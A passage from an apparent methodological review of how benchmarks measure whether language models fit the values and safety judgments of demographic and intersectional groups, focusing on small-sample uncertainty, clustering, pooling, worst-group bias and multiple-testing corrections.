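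Ratings did not clearly differ between the main ethnic groups. Men and women probably differed, but the chance of a large difference was only 38%. Clearer differences appeared when ethnicity and gender were considered together. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to give a rating other than "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe. A benchmark with one category for Asian women would average these opposite tendencies.

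Both results have weaknesses. Only 24 raters were East Asian, counting both men and women. The statistical models also have no term for country, so some of the effect for South Asian women may come from differences between India and the United States.

The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating from Indigenous raters rose from 20% for conversations that experts judged harmless to 53% for those they judged extremely harmful, compared with a rise of only 11 percentage points for White raters. Indigenous raters without education beyond high school also appeared 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe. But there were only ten Indigenous raters in total, across all levels of education, and the 95% interval for this estimate runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are consistent with no difference.

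Allowing for intersections barely improved the predictions overall. The attributes and the phase of data collection explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings when their effects were only added together, and 29.7% when they could also interact. The findings for particular groups can still hold, because overall fit is an average over all ratings and a large effect in a small group hardly changes it.

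*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents a public collection of safety ratings, designed for comparing how different populations judge the same conversations. One part has 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India, like the first part of Homan and colleagues' data, so the two probably share a source. SimBench also includes this part. Hu and colleagues report that their version groups its 173 raters by country, age, gender and education. It has no ethnicity variable, so it could not show the difference between South Asian and East Asian women.

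### How much country explains in Europe

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its position. A respondent's score depends on how close their answers are to the model's on each scale, averaged over the questions that all ten models answered.

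Among countries, Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, a gap of 0.090. The largest gap for any single attribute was smaller, at 0.051, between Protestants at the top and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at the bottom. People who found it hardest to live on their income scored about 0.04 lower than those who found it easiest, and men scored about 0.01 lower than women.

Differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to match the whole sample on education and religiosity. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. This suggests that countries don't differ only because some have more graduates or fewer religious people.

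Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. This was at least as much as 15 other attributes explained together, including age, education, income and religion. Country and the other attributes combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. A benchmark that uses only one of the two therefore misses differences that the other would show.

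How much country matters depends on the questions. The full set covers subjects such as climate change, European unification and gay rights. On a subset of 21 questions about personal values, where respondents say how much a described person is like them, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Grouping by country may therefore suit a benchmark about public policy better than one about personal values.

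Wightman and colleagues also looked for intersectional effects by comparing a regression that adds up the effects of separate attributes with a method that can find combinations of them. Including combinations barely improved the predictions for any model except Mistral Large. They conclude that there are probably no large intersectional groups whose scores differ much from what their separate attributes predict.

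An intersection can score much lower than expected and still add little to the explained variation if it contains few people. Suppose 2% of respondents belong to an intersection, and their scores are a full standard deviation lower than their separate attributes predict. Accounting for this would explain only about 2% more of the variation (0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196). In the invented example with men and women, by contrast, separate effects explain none of the variation and the combination explains all of it. The European results make a failure on that scale unlikely for these models and questions, but they do not rule out serious failures in small intersections.

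Averaging over models can also mislead. When Wightman and colleagues combined the ten models, the youngest and oldest respondents scored below average, but individual models had quite different age patterns. For these two groups, the choice of model matters more than the combined result suggests.

### A group score is also an average

Suppose a group has two members, who answer 2 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that answers 5 for both matches the group's average exactly but is three points away from each person. Scoring the model against each member would reveal this distance, but the mean of those scores would still not show whether the model fits everyone moderately well or fits some people perfectly and others not at all.

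In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models replace a person's views with those of the person's group. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status of each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models then had to answer 55 of the survey's questions as each respondent would.

For each person, Zhong and colleagues took the group's median answer to every question. They counted the person as pulled towards the group if the model's answers were closer to these medians than the person's own answers were. Replacing the model with another randomly chosen member of the group results in about 50% of people being counted as pulled, since either of two members is equally likely to be closer to the medians.

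| Model | Fit without profile | Fit with profile | People pulled towards their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% |

Fit is the correlation between a model's answers and the person's own, averaged over the 1,000 people. Profiles improved fit for five of the seven models. In those five, the pull towards the group was stronger for all six attributes than it would be with randomly shuffled groups.

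If a model is given only a person's profile, the group's typical answer is a sensible guess, and a model that always gave it would have a rate close to 100%. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. But the results do show that a model can improve its average fit while treating members of a group as more alike than they are.

A low rate is not necessarily good either. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with simulated conversations in which the person's details came up gradually. The share of people pulled towards their group fell for every model, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the typical ones without getting closer to the individual's, and its fit fell from 0.613 to 0.539 for conversations about careers and 0.574 for those about investments.

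### Groups that content targets

Some benchmarks publish scores for minority groups that don't depend on those groups' opinions. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 requests in English and Portuguese, each of which tries to get a model to produce hateful text about one of 16 minorities. A group's score is the share of requests about that group that the model refuses.

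The same model's refusal rate differed by up to 42% depending on which group a request targeted. Qwen3 32B refused 31% of requests aimed at Black people, 7% of those aimed at people with mental disabilities and 8% of those aimed at people with physical disabilities. It refused 16% of requests overall.

The groups in MiJaBench are the targets of harmful content and don't set the standard for a good response. Three experts labelled a sample of 2,112 responses by whether the model had produced the harmful content, and three language models judged the full set by majority vote. The score for people with disabilities therefore measures how well a model protects them from one kind of abuse, not how well its answers fit their values.

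The safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed can be grouped by whom a conversation concerns or by who rated it. The conversation about the lynching tree, for example, concerns violence against Black Americans, and the data also record how Black raters judged it. Benchmark developers who report a score "for Black people" should state which of the two they measured.

### The objection that groups are not uniform

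Demographic scores may encourage people to think that everyone in a group shares the same values. Wightman and colleagues raise a related concern about their own study, citing the communication scholar Brenda Dervin, who argued in 1989 that research categories are inventions that may mainly serve their inventors. People with a minority view may share something that no standard category captures.

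Homan and colleagues combined people such as American Indians, Mexican Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders into one Indigenous group, partly to protect the privacy of ten raters. Their "other" category had four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who preferred not to give their ethnicity, and one who chose "other". Raters in this category appeared 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give a rating other than "safe", but it's hard to say whose views that number reflects.

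Averaging a group's scores doesn't require its members to be alike. If the score measures agreement with each respondent, every member's own answer counts. The objection that group scores treat members as alike is much stronger against methods that give a group one correct answer, including the contested-win rate. It also applies to asking a model to answer as "a Muslim" or "an older woman". But dropping demographic groups altogether would make it impossible to find out whether a model serves Muslims worse than Protestants.

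Grouping people by their views avoids the assumption that members of a demographic group agree with each other. OvertonBench does this by clustering people according to their votes on statements. A Catholic who disagrees with most Catholics can then be in a cluster with people who share her view.

When researchers cluster people by their answers, the choice of questions affects the worst-cluster score. Suppose they divide people by their answer to one yes-or-no question, then score a model on the same question. Any model that gives one answer will score 1 for one cluster and 0 for the other, so its worst-cluster score will be 0. Researchers can avoid this by forming clusters from some questions and scoring the model on others.

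Clusters can also be unstable. Suppose 40 people answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 9, 20 people answer 5 and 40 people answer 9. K-means, a common method, chooses clusters that minimize the squared distances within them. If researchers ask for two clusters, the 20 people in the middle fit equally well with either side. If one person changes their answer from 1 to 9, k-means groups all 20 with the people who answered 1, and if one person instead changes from 9 to 1, it groups them with the people who answered 9.

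Now suppose that on other questions a model scores 0.90 for the people who answered 1, 0.30 for the middle and 0.60 for those who answered 9. The score for each cluster would be about:

| Clusters | Scores | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle joins those who answered 1 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Middle joins those who answered 9 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three clusters | 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.30 |

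The worst-group score can halve when researchers ask for three clusters instead of two, and it can change by 0.10 when one or two people change an answer. Researchers can check how stable the clusters are by repeating the clustering on random subsets of respondents and seeing whether the same people stay together. Demographic groups don't have this problem, because a person's age or religion doesn't depend on how anyone else answered.

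Clusters are also harder for the people in them to recognise. Muslims can look up a model's score for Muslims and complain about it, but someone in the third cluster of a benchmark is unlikely to know they belong to it.

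## How precisely a small group can be measured

Dividing people into finer groups can reveal more failures, but it leaves fewer people in each group. A score from a few people depends partly on who happened to take part, so chance may produce a low score or hide a failure.

### The margin of error for one group

Suppose $n$ members of a group each give one judgment of a model, and the model agrees with a share $p$ of the whole group. Each judgment counts as 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, so its variance (the average squared distance from $p$) is

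$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Averaging $n$ independent judgments divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical gap between the sample's score and the whole group's:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of random samples produce a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Halving this margin takes four times as many people. At 70% agreement, the margin is about 18 percentage points with 25 people, 9 with 100 and 4.5 with 400.

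The group's share of the population makes almost no difference to this calculation. A sample of twenty Catholics is as imprecise as a sample of twenty Quakers. Small groups have wide margins of error because a benchmark that recruits at random gets few of their members.

The simple margin breaks down when a group is small and its score is near 0 or 1. If a model disagreed with all 20 members of group D, the formula would put the margin at zero, as though 20 people had settled the matter. The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true score instead of the observed one, and keeping every true score that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed score. With observed score $\hat s$ and $z=1.96$, the interval is

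$$\frac{\hat s+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 0 agreements out of 20, the interval runs from 0 to 0.16. If each member of D gives one judgment, Model 1's score of 0.20 means 4 agreements out of 20, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.42. Model 2's score of 0.75 means 15 out of 20, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. These intervals don't overlap, so even 20 people are enough to show that Model 1 fits D very badly.

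Twenty people are too few to show that Model 2 fits group D well. Its true score for D could be 0.84, the same as for group A, or 0.55. Model 5's 0.01 lead over Model 2 on the worst-group score means even less, since one person's answer changes the score of a group of 20 by 0.05.

### How many people it takes to find a failure

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose a model is supposed to agree with 80% of every group, but for one group the true figure is 70%. A standard test flags the group if its score falls more than 1.96 standard errors below 80%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, that cutoff has to be 0.84 standard errors above 70%, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The two distances must add up to the gap of 0.10:

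$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}+0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}}=0.10$$

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 137 members of the group. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 6,850 respondents to include that many. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 528 members. With only 20 members, the test would detect a fall to 70% about 23% of the time, though it would almost never miss a fall to 20%.

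This calculation treats the 80% as known exactly. That's reasonable for a fixed standard or the score of a very large group, but if researchers compare two small groups, both scores are uncertain. Telling 80% from 70% then takes about 293 people in each group. (Testing many groups at once raises the numbers further.)

A low-power test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the groups are equal. Herlihy and colleagues studied a program that selects hospital patients for extra care. They found no reliable difference between demographic groups in how often the program missed patients who needed that care, but the intervals were so wide that they attributed this finding to the sample size and did not conclude that the program served everyone equally.

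Comparing two models can be more precise than comparing two groups, because the same people can judge both models. In group C, Model 1 agrees with 56 of the 80 members and Model 2 with 64. If Model 2 agrees with everyone Model 1 does plus eight more, chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If it gains 16 members and loses eight, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The group scores are the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how many people's results changed in each direction.

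### Many answers from few people

Most benchmarks ask each person several questions, which makes the sample look larger than it is. If 20 people answer 50 questions each, the simple formula applied to all 1,000 answers gives a margin of 2.8 points for a score of 70%. But someone who disagrees with the model about abortion is more likely to disagree with it about divorce, so each extra answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from a new person.

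Answers to the same question also tend to be correlated. If all 20 people in a group give the same answer, the model agrees with all of them or none of them, so their 20 answers provide no more information about its agreement with the group than one answer would.

The effective sample size is the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision. Let $n$ people answer $m$ questions each. Let $\rho_r$ be the share of the variance that comes from differences between respondents, and $\rho_q$ the share that comes from differences between questions. Then

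$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{\rho_r}{n}+\dfrac{\rho_q}{m}+\dfrac{1-\rho_r-\rho_q}{nm}}$$

If $\rho_r$ is 0.2 and $\rho_q$ is zero, the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 93 independent ones, and the margin is 9.3 points. Asking the same 20 people more questions could never raise this effective number above 100. If $\rho_q$ is 0.3 instead, the effective number falls to 61 and the margin rises to 11.5 points.

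Someone who wants to know how the model handles contested questions in general should include the term for questions, because another 50 questions might have produced a different score. The term is unnecessary if only the original 50 questions matter.

Ignoring this kind of clustering can lead to false findings about intersections. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers to see how often speech recognition systems misheard people of different races and genders. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that combinations of race and gender had effects beyond those of race and gender separately. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared, but the separate effects of race and gender remained.

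### The human target is uncertain too

Chance differences between the human sample and the whole group also affect scores that compare distributions, and these differences tend to be larger when the sample is small. Suppose a group splits exactly 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and a model also answers 50–50. If researchers survey 20 members, the total variation distance between the model and the sample will average about 0.09, even though the model matches the group exactly. With 400 members, it will average about 0.02.

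Asking more questions doesn't remove this error, because distances can't be negative, so the errors can't cancel out. Small groups will therefore look worse served than large ones even when the model fits both equally well. Researchers can estimate the effect by drawing many samples of 20 from a large group and measuring how far each one is from that group's full distribution.

OvertonBench also depends on very small samples. Each question has about 60 respondents, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them has only about three holders. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found an average of 9.6 viewpoints per political question and 7.1 on each of the others, or about six to nine people per viewpoint.

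When a group is small, the few people who rate a response for it decide whether the benchmark counts their viewpoint as covered. If half of all the people who hold a view would rate a response 5 and the other half 2, the true average is 3.5, and the response should fail. With only three raters, it passes half the time, because two 5s and a 2 average exactly 4, which is enough to pass.

Averaging over 60 questions evens out some of these errors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also allow for clustering by question when they calculate standard errors. Even so, only Gemma 3 27B, which came last of the eight models, had an unweighted score that differed reliably from the average. Much of the order among the other seven may be due to chance.

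### Low scores for non-binary people in DiverValue-Bench

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced *MVPBench*, which they have since revised and renamed DiverValue-Bench. It has 23,763 questions written for 1,396 people from 74 countries and regions. A model receives a person's profile and a question, and judges decide whether its answer fits that person's stated preferences. In the Western part of the sample, most of the five models scored between 46.1% and 65.9% for non-binary people, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 79%. Most models had similar scores for men and women.

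These figures probably describe about 16 people. In the first version of the benchmark, two models scored 91.01% and 57.68% for the same group, which match 243 and 154 out of 267 answers. The newer percentages also fit 267 answers, and each person has about 17 questions.

The group can't be much larger than that, because everyone in the benchmark comes from an earlier dataset called PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, counts 21 non-binary people among PRISM's 1,500 participants worldwide. Five earlier projects that collected human feedback on language models had even fewer. Percentages in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) imply that none of the five had more than about five non-binary people.

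The interval for the group depends on how similar each person's answers are:

| How similar one person's answers are | Effective sample | Interval for 46.1% | Interval for 65.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 267 | 40–52% | 60–71% |
| Moderately similar ($\rho_r=0.2$) | about 65 | 35–58% | 54–76% |
| All the same | 16 | 25–69% | 42–84% |

The middle row is a guess at a realistic case. If it is right, the lowest score could come from a model that fails most non-binary people or from one that serves more than half of them fairly well.

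Some groups in the benchmark are smaller still. The scores for people born in Brazil range from 5.6% to 27.8%, which match 1 and 5 out of 18 answers, and all 18 may come from one person. In the East Asian part, all five models scored 0% for people aged 65 and over, which Liang and colleagues treat as a sign of sparse data. They describe their subgroup scores as "sample-level diagnostic signals" and warn against drawing conclusions about populations from them.

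These intervals also leave out errors in the reference answers. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote both the questions and the reference answers, so the people themselves never said which answer they preferred. Human reviewers agreed with the judges' verdicts 87.5% of the time, with an interval of 82.2% to 91.4%. The judging method seems to matter more than the sample. The model Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 91% for non-binary people in the first version, which used a yes-or-no verdict. In the revised version, which combines several judges, it apparently scored no more than 65.9%.

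### Recruiting more members

The most direct remedy is to oversample small groups, so that they make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. Researchers first decide how precise each group score has to be, then recruit enough people from each group to reach that precision. They calculate the group scores as usual. For the respondent-weighted average, they weight each group's score by its true population share, as Petrova and colleagues did, so that the extra recruits don't distort the result.

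Sampling more people from small groups makes the average less precise if the total sample stays the same. If the running example had 250 people from each group instead of 700, 200, 80 and 20, D's margin under Model 2 would fall from 19 points to 5.4, but the margin for the respondent-weighted average would rise from 2.3 points to 3.3.

Oversampling gives an accurate group score only if the extra recruits resemble the rest of their group. Members of a small religion who answer online surveys may be younger and less devout than those who don't, and recruiting more of them would make the estimate more precise but no more representative. Researchers need to know the group's share of the population to weight the overall average, but not to calculate the group's own score.

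### Borrowing information from other groups

When recruiting more people is too expensive or the group is too small, researchers can use statistical methods that also draw on data from other respondents. Published tests exist for three of these methods, but they used hospital records, census data, financial data and speech recordings. How well the methods work for contested values is still an open question.

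Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which estimates the scores of all intersections together. It starts from each group's raw score and describes the group by its attributes, such as "Hispanic", "over 80" and "female". It then fits a regression in which each attribute can raise or lower the score and each intersection can also have an effect of its own. A penalty pulls these effects towards zero unless the data support them, and larger groups count for more in the fit. The method returns the raw scores if there is no penalty and gives every group the same score if the penalty is very large. Researchers choose a penalty between these extremes by testing how well the regression predicts data it wasn't fitted to.

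Structured regression works best if the effects of different attributes mostly add up, so that the score for older Hispanic women is close to what the separate effects of age, ethnicity and gender would predict. In samples of 5,000 hospital patients, nearly half of the 32 intersections had fewer than 25 people. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A group of 20 would get the same 20% narrowing from 11 more people, so the gain is useful but limited.

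*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar idea. It treats a group's true score as the sum of a shared level, an effect for each attribute and an effect for their intersection. It uses the data to estimate how large each kind of effect tends to be, then finds the most probable set of true scores given those sizes and the raw results. It can also use the same model's group scores from other datasets, which for a value benchmark might mean other surveys. The method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that individual results vary equally in every group.

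With information from other datasets, SureMap roughly halved the typical error of the raw scores in a test on census data from 50 American states and territories, though it did worse than the raw scores in two of them. In a test on speech recordings, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Another approach is to train a generative model on the real test data, have it produce many artificial members of a small group, and score the AI system on those, as van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) do in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* They estimate the uncertainty by training several generators and comparing the results. For groups defined by two attributes, the approach reduced the average error by about 41%, from 20.29 with real data alone to 11.90.

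The generator learns patterns from the whole dataset and applies them to the small group, so the method assumes that those patterns hold there. That assumption is more plausible for the link between education and income than for opinions on which a minority differs from everyone else. Van Breugel and colleagues focus on data in tables and warn that the method may fail when a group has only a few real members.

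### How pooling can hide a failure

Structured regression and SureMap are forms of partial pooling, which moves a small group's score towards what other groups' scores suggest. The simplest version moves it towards the overall mean. Herlihy and colleagues give the formula

$$\hat s_g=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g-\mu)$$

in which $Z_g$ is the group's raw score, $\mu$ is the mean of the groups, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups, and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the group's score. The fraction is close to 1 for a large group, which keeps its own score, and close to 0 for a tiny group when the groups are much alike.

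With only the four groups of the running example, D's score under Model 1 moves from 0.20 to about 0.28. The change is small because D's own score makes the groups look very different, which raises $\tau$.

Now suppose that D is one of 50 groups, that the mean is 0.80, and that most of the others score close to it, so $\tau$ is 0.06. The variance of a single answer is about 0.16, so $\sigma_g^2$ for D's 20 members is 0.16/20, or 0.008. The fraction is then 0.0036/0.0116, or 0.31, and the pooled estimate is

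$$0.80+0.31\times(0.20-0.80)\approx0.61$$

The same model gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.71. If D's true score is 0.20, a model that fails four out of five members of the group appears to fit most of them, and the interval makes this wrong result look reliable. Pooling also shrinks the difference between models. D's score under Model 2 only rises from 0.75 to 0.78, so Model 2's lead for D falls from 0.55 to 0.17.

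Pooling makes the estimate for D worse because D isn't like the other groups. For most of the 50 groups, a score far from the mean is probably due to chance, and moving it towards the mean makes it more accurate. The tests of structured regression and SureMap measured error averaged over groups, and that average can improve while the estimate for one unusual group gets much worse. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates are biased towards showing too little disparity, and urge users to look at confidence intervals as well.

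In the speech recognition data, Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression pulled both rates towards the mean. It pulled them further when Herlihy and colleagues counted speakers instead of recordings, because the groups were then smaller.

A researcher can check for this by comparing the pooled estimate with the raw score and its interval. D's raw interval under Model 1 is 0.08 to 0.42, and the pooled estimate of 0.61 is well outside it. The researcher can also check how unusual D's raw score would be if D were an ordinary member of the set. Raw scores for groups of D's size should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0036+0.008}$, or 0.108, and D's score is more than five standard deviations below the mean. Either result is a good reason to report the raw score instead of the pooled one. A third option is to recruit 50 more members of D.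 The model should agree with about 31 of them if the pooled estimate is right, or about 10 if the raw score is right.

The first two checks work for D because its failure is so large that 20 people were enough to reveal it without pooling. If D's true and raw scores were both 0.60, pooling would raise the estimate to 0.74. The raw interval would be 0.39 to 0.78, which includes the pooled estimate, and the raw score would be less than two standard deviations below the mean. D would therefore pass both checks, even though pooling would cut its shortfall from 20 points to about 6. Only more respondents from D could show which figure was closer to the truth.

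## Searching many groups for the worst one

A worst-group score is the lowest score among all the groups. Choosing the lowest is more likely to select a group whose sampled members happened to disagree with the model unusually often, so the reported score tends to be lower than any group's true score.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 groups of 50 people, each person gives one judgment, and the model truly agrees with 80% of every group. The standard error of each group's score is 5.7 percentage points. Each score is right on average, but the lowest of the 20 averages about 69%, and there is a 71% chance that at least one group scores 70% or less. The result depends heavily on how researchers divide the same 1,000 people:

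| Groups | People per group | True score of every group | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 80% | 77% |
| 20 | 50 | 80% | 69% |
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 45% |

The model is equally good for everyone in all three rows. A benchmark with more or smaller groups therefore makes a model look less fair, even when there are no real differences between groups. With 20 groups, raising the average lowest score from 69% to 77% would take 500 people per group instead of 50. If the groups differ in size, the lowest score usually comes from a small one, because small groups have wider margins of error.

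The lowest-scoring group will also tend to score higher when researchers measure it again. In this example, its expected score with new respondents is 80%, a gain of 11 points. If a developer retrains the model to help that group and then tests it on new people, the score will probably rise even if the retraining did nothing. Testing the old model on the same new people would show how much of the gain came from retraining. If the groups' true scores differ, only part of the shortfall disappears. When those scores vary about as much as the sampling error, roughly half of the worst group's distance from the mean is due to chance.

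A simple safeguard is to simulate the lowest score that would occur if every group had the same true score, and compare it with the lowest observed score. With 20 groups of 50 and a true score of 80%, the lowest score is 68% or less in nearly half of all samples. It is 58% or less in fewer than 1%, so a score that low would be good evidence of a real failure.

### Inflated measures of inequality

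Lum and colleagues showed that the same problem affects six common summaries of the differences between groups: the best-to-worst gap and ratio, the largest and the average deviation from the mean, the variance, and the generalised entropy index (a measure borrowed from research on income inequality). They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, with true scores evenly spaced from a lower limit up to 0.9. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, all six summaries were too high on average. The error grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller, and it was present even when every group had a true score of 0.9.

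The number of groups can mislead a developer who compares disparities across different kinds of groups. A model tested on 40 languages may appear to have larger disparities by language than by age because there are more languages than age groups. Lum and colleagues warn that the developer might then try to remove a disparity that doesn't exist by adding fairness constraints that make the model worse for everyone.

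The variance is the easiest of the six to correct, because its error has an exact formula. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of group $g$'s score and $G$ is the number of groups, then

$$\text{expected observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sigma_g^2$$

In the example with 20 groups of 50, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance averages 0.0032, which makes the groups appear to have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance and replaces any negative result with zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for combining results from different experiments.

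Calculating an interval for the corrected variance is harder. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. But the observed group scores already differ by chance, and each new sample adds more chance variation. For groups of 50 people with a score of 80%, the variance from chance is 0.0032 in the original data and about 0.0063 in a bootstrap sample. Subtracting 0.0032 from the variance of each bootstrap sample therefore removes only about half of the chance variance.

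The double correction of Lum and colleagues subtracts both layers. If $Y_g^*$ is group $g$'s score in the bootstrap sample and $n_g$ its number of members, the amount to subtract is the average over groups of

$$\frac{2Y_g^*(1-Y_g^*)}{n_g}-\frac{Y_g^*(1-Y_g^*)}{n_g^2}$$

They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. These are the percentages of simulations in which a 95% interval contained the true variance:

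| Group sizes | True scores | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | all equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| 10 to 90 | all equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| 50 each | from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| 10 to 90 | from 0.1 to 0.9 | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary intervals never included zero. A researcher using them would have reported a disparity every time.

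The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured how often it correctly identified high earners in five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The model may still have served some groups worse than others, because the test set had too few people in the smallest racial and age groups to rule out a serious failure for either. American Indians and Eskimos (the dataset's term) made up 0.9% of the test set, and the oldest age group made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

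The double correction works only for the variance. It doesn't correct the lowest score, and it can't identify which group has a problem.

### Sixty tests and three false alarms

To identify which groups a system serves worse than the standard requires, researchers usually test each group separately. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the system met the standard for that group. Researchers often flag a group when its p-value is below 5%.

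If all the groups are fine, 60 such tests will produce three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. OpinionQA's 60 demographic groups overlap, so the tests would not be independent. The average would still be three, but the false alarms would tend to occur together, because an unlucky sample of Catholics also affects the scores of other groups that include many Catholics.

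The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however much the groups overlap. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and sometimes flags more groups. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $5\%/m$, the next with $5\%/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

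The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $5\%\times k/m$, finds the last one that passes, and flags that group and every group before it. These are the results for eight groups:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
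| 0.002 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | all three |
| 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.015 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 | none |
| 0.46 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 | none |
| 0.77 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | none |

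Without correction, researchers would flag five groups. They would flag one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't work for every kind of overlap between groups, but *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) proves that it works in large samples for overlapping groups if each result is either 0 or 1 and the standard is known in advance. Agreement with each respondent, measured against a fixed bar, meets both conditions.

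Researchers can also reduce the number of tests. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, while comparing each group with one reference takes 20. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a set of statistical tools for medical imaging models, compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it, such as younger women with older men, and applies the Holm correction. These tests would find no difference in the earlier example of a model that agrees only with older men and younger women, because each group scores exactly the same as its reference. Comparing each group with everyone outside it would reveal the failure.

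### Intervals that hold for every group at once

With 20 independent groups, the ordinary 95% confidence intervals all contain their groups' true scores only 36% of the time. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all 20 contain the true scores 95% of the time, so they remain valid for whichever group a reader picks out after seeing the results.

Cherian and Candès calculate them with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the data, record how far each group's score moves from its observed value, adjust these movements for group size, and keep only the largest. Repeating this many times shows how large the biggest error is likely to be, which sets the margin for every group. Groups that share most of their members have errors that move together, and the bootstrap accounts for this, so the intervals can be narrower than Bonferroni's.

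In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 artificial data points and a model that predicts a range meant to contain each outcome 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping groups defined by intervals of the input variable. They concluded with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every group of width 1, and at least 83.0% in every group of width 2. A value benchmark could use the same method to state a minimum level of agreement that holds for all its groups.

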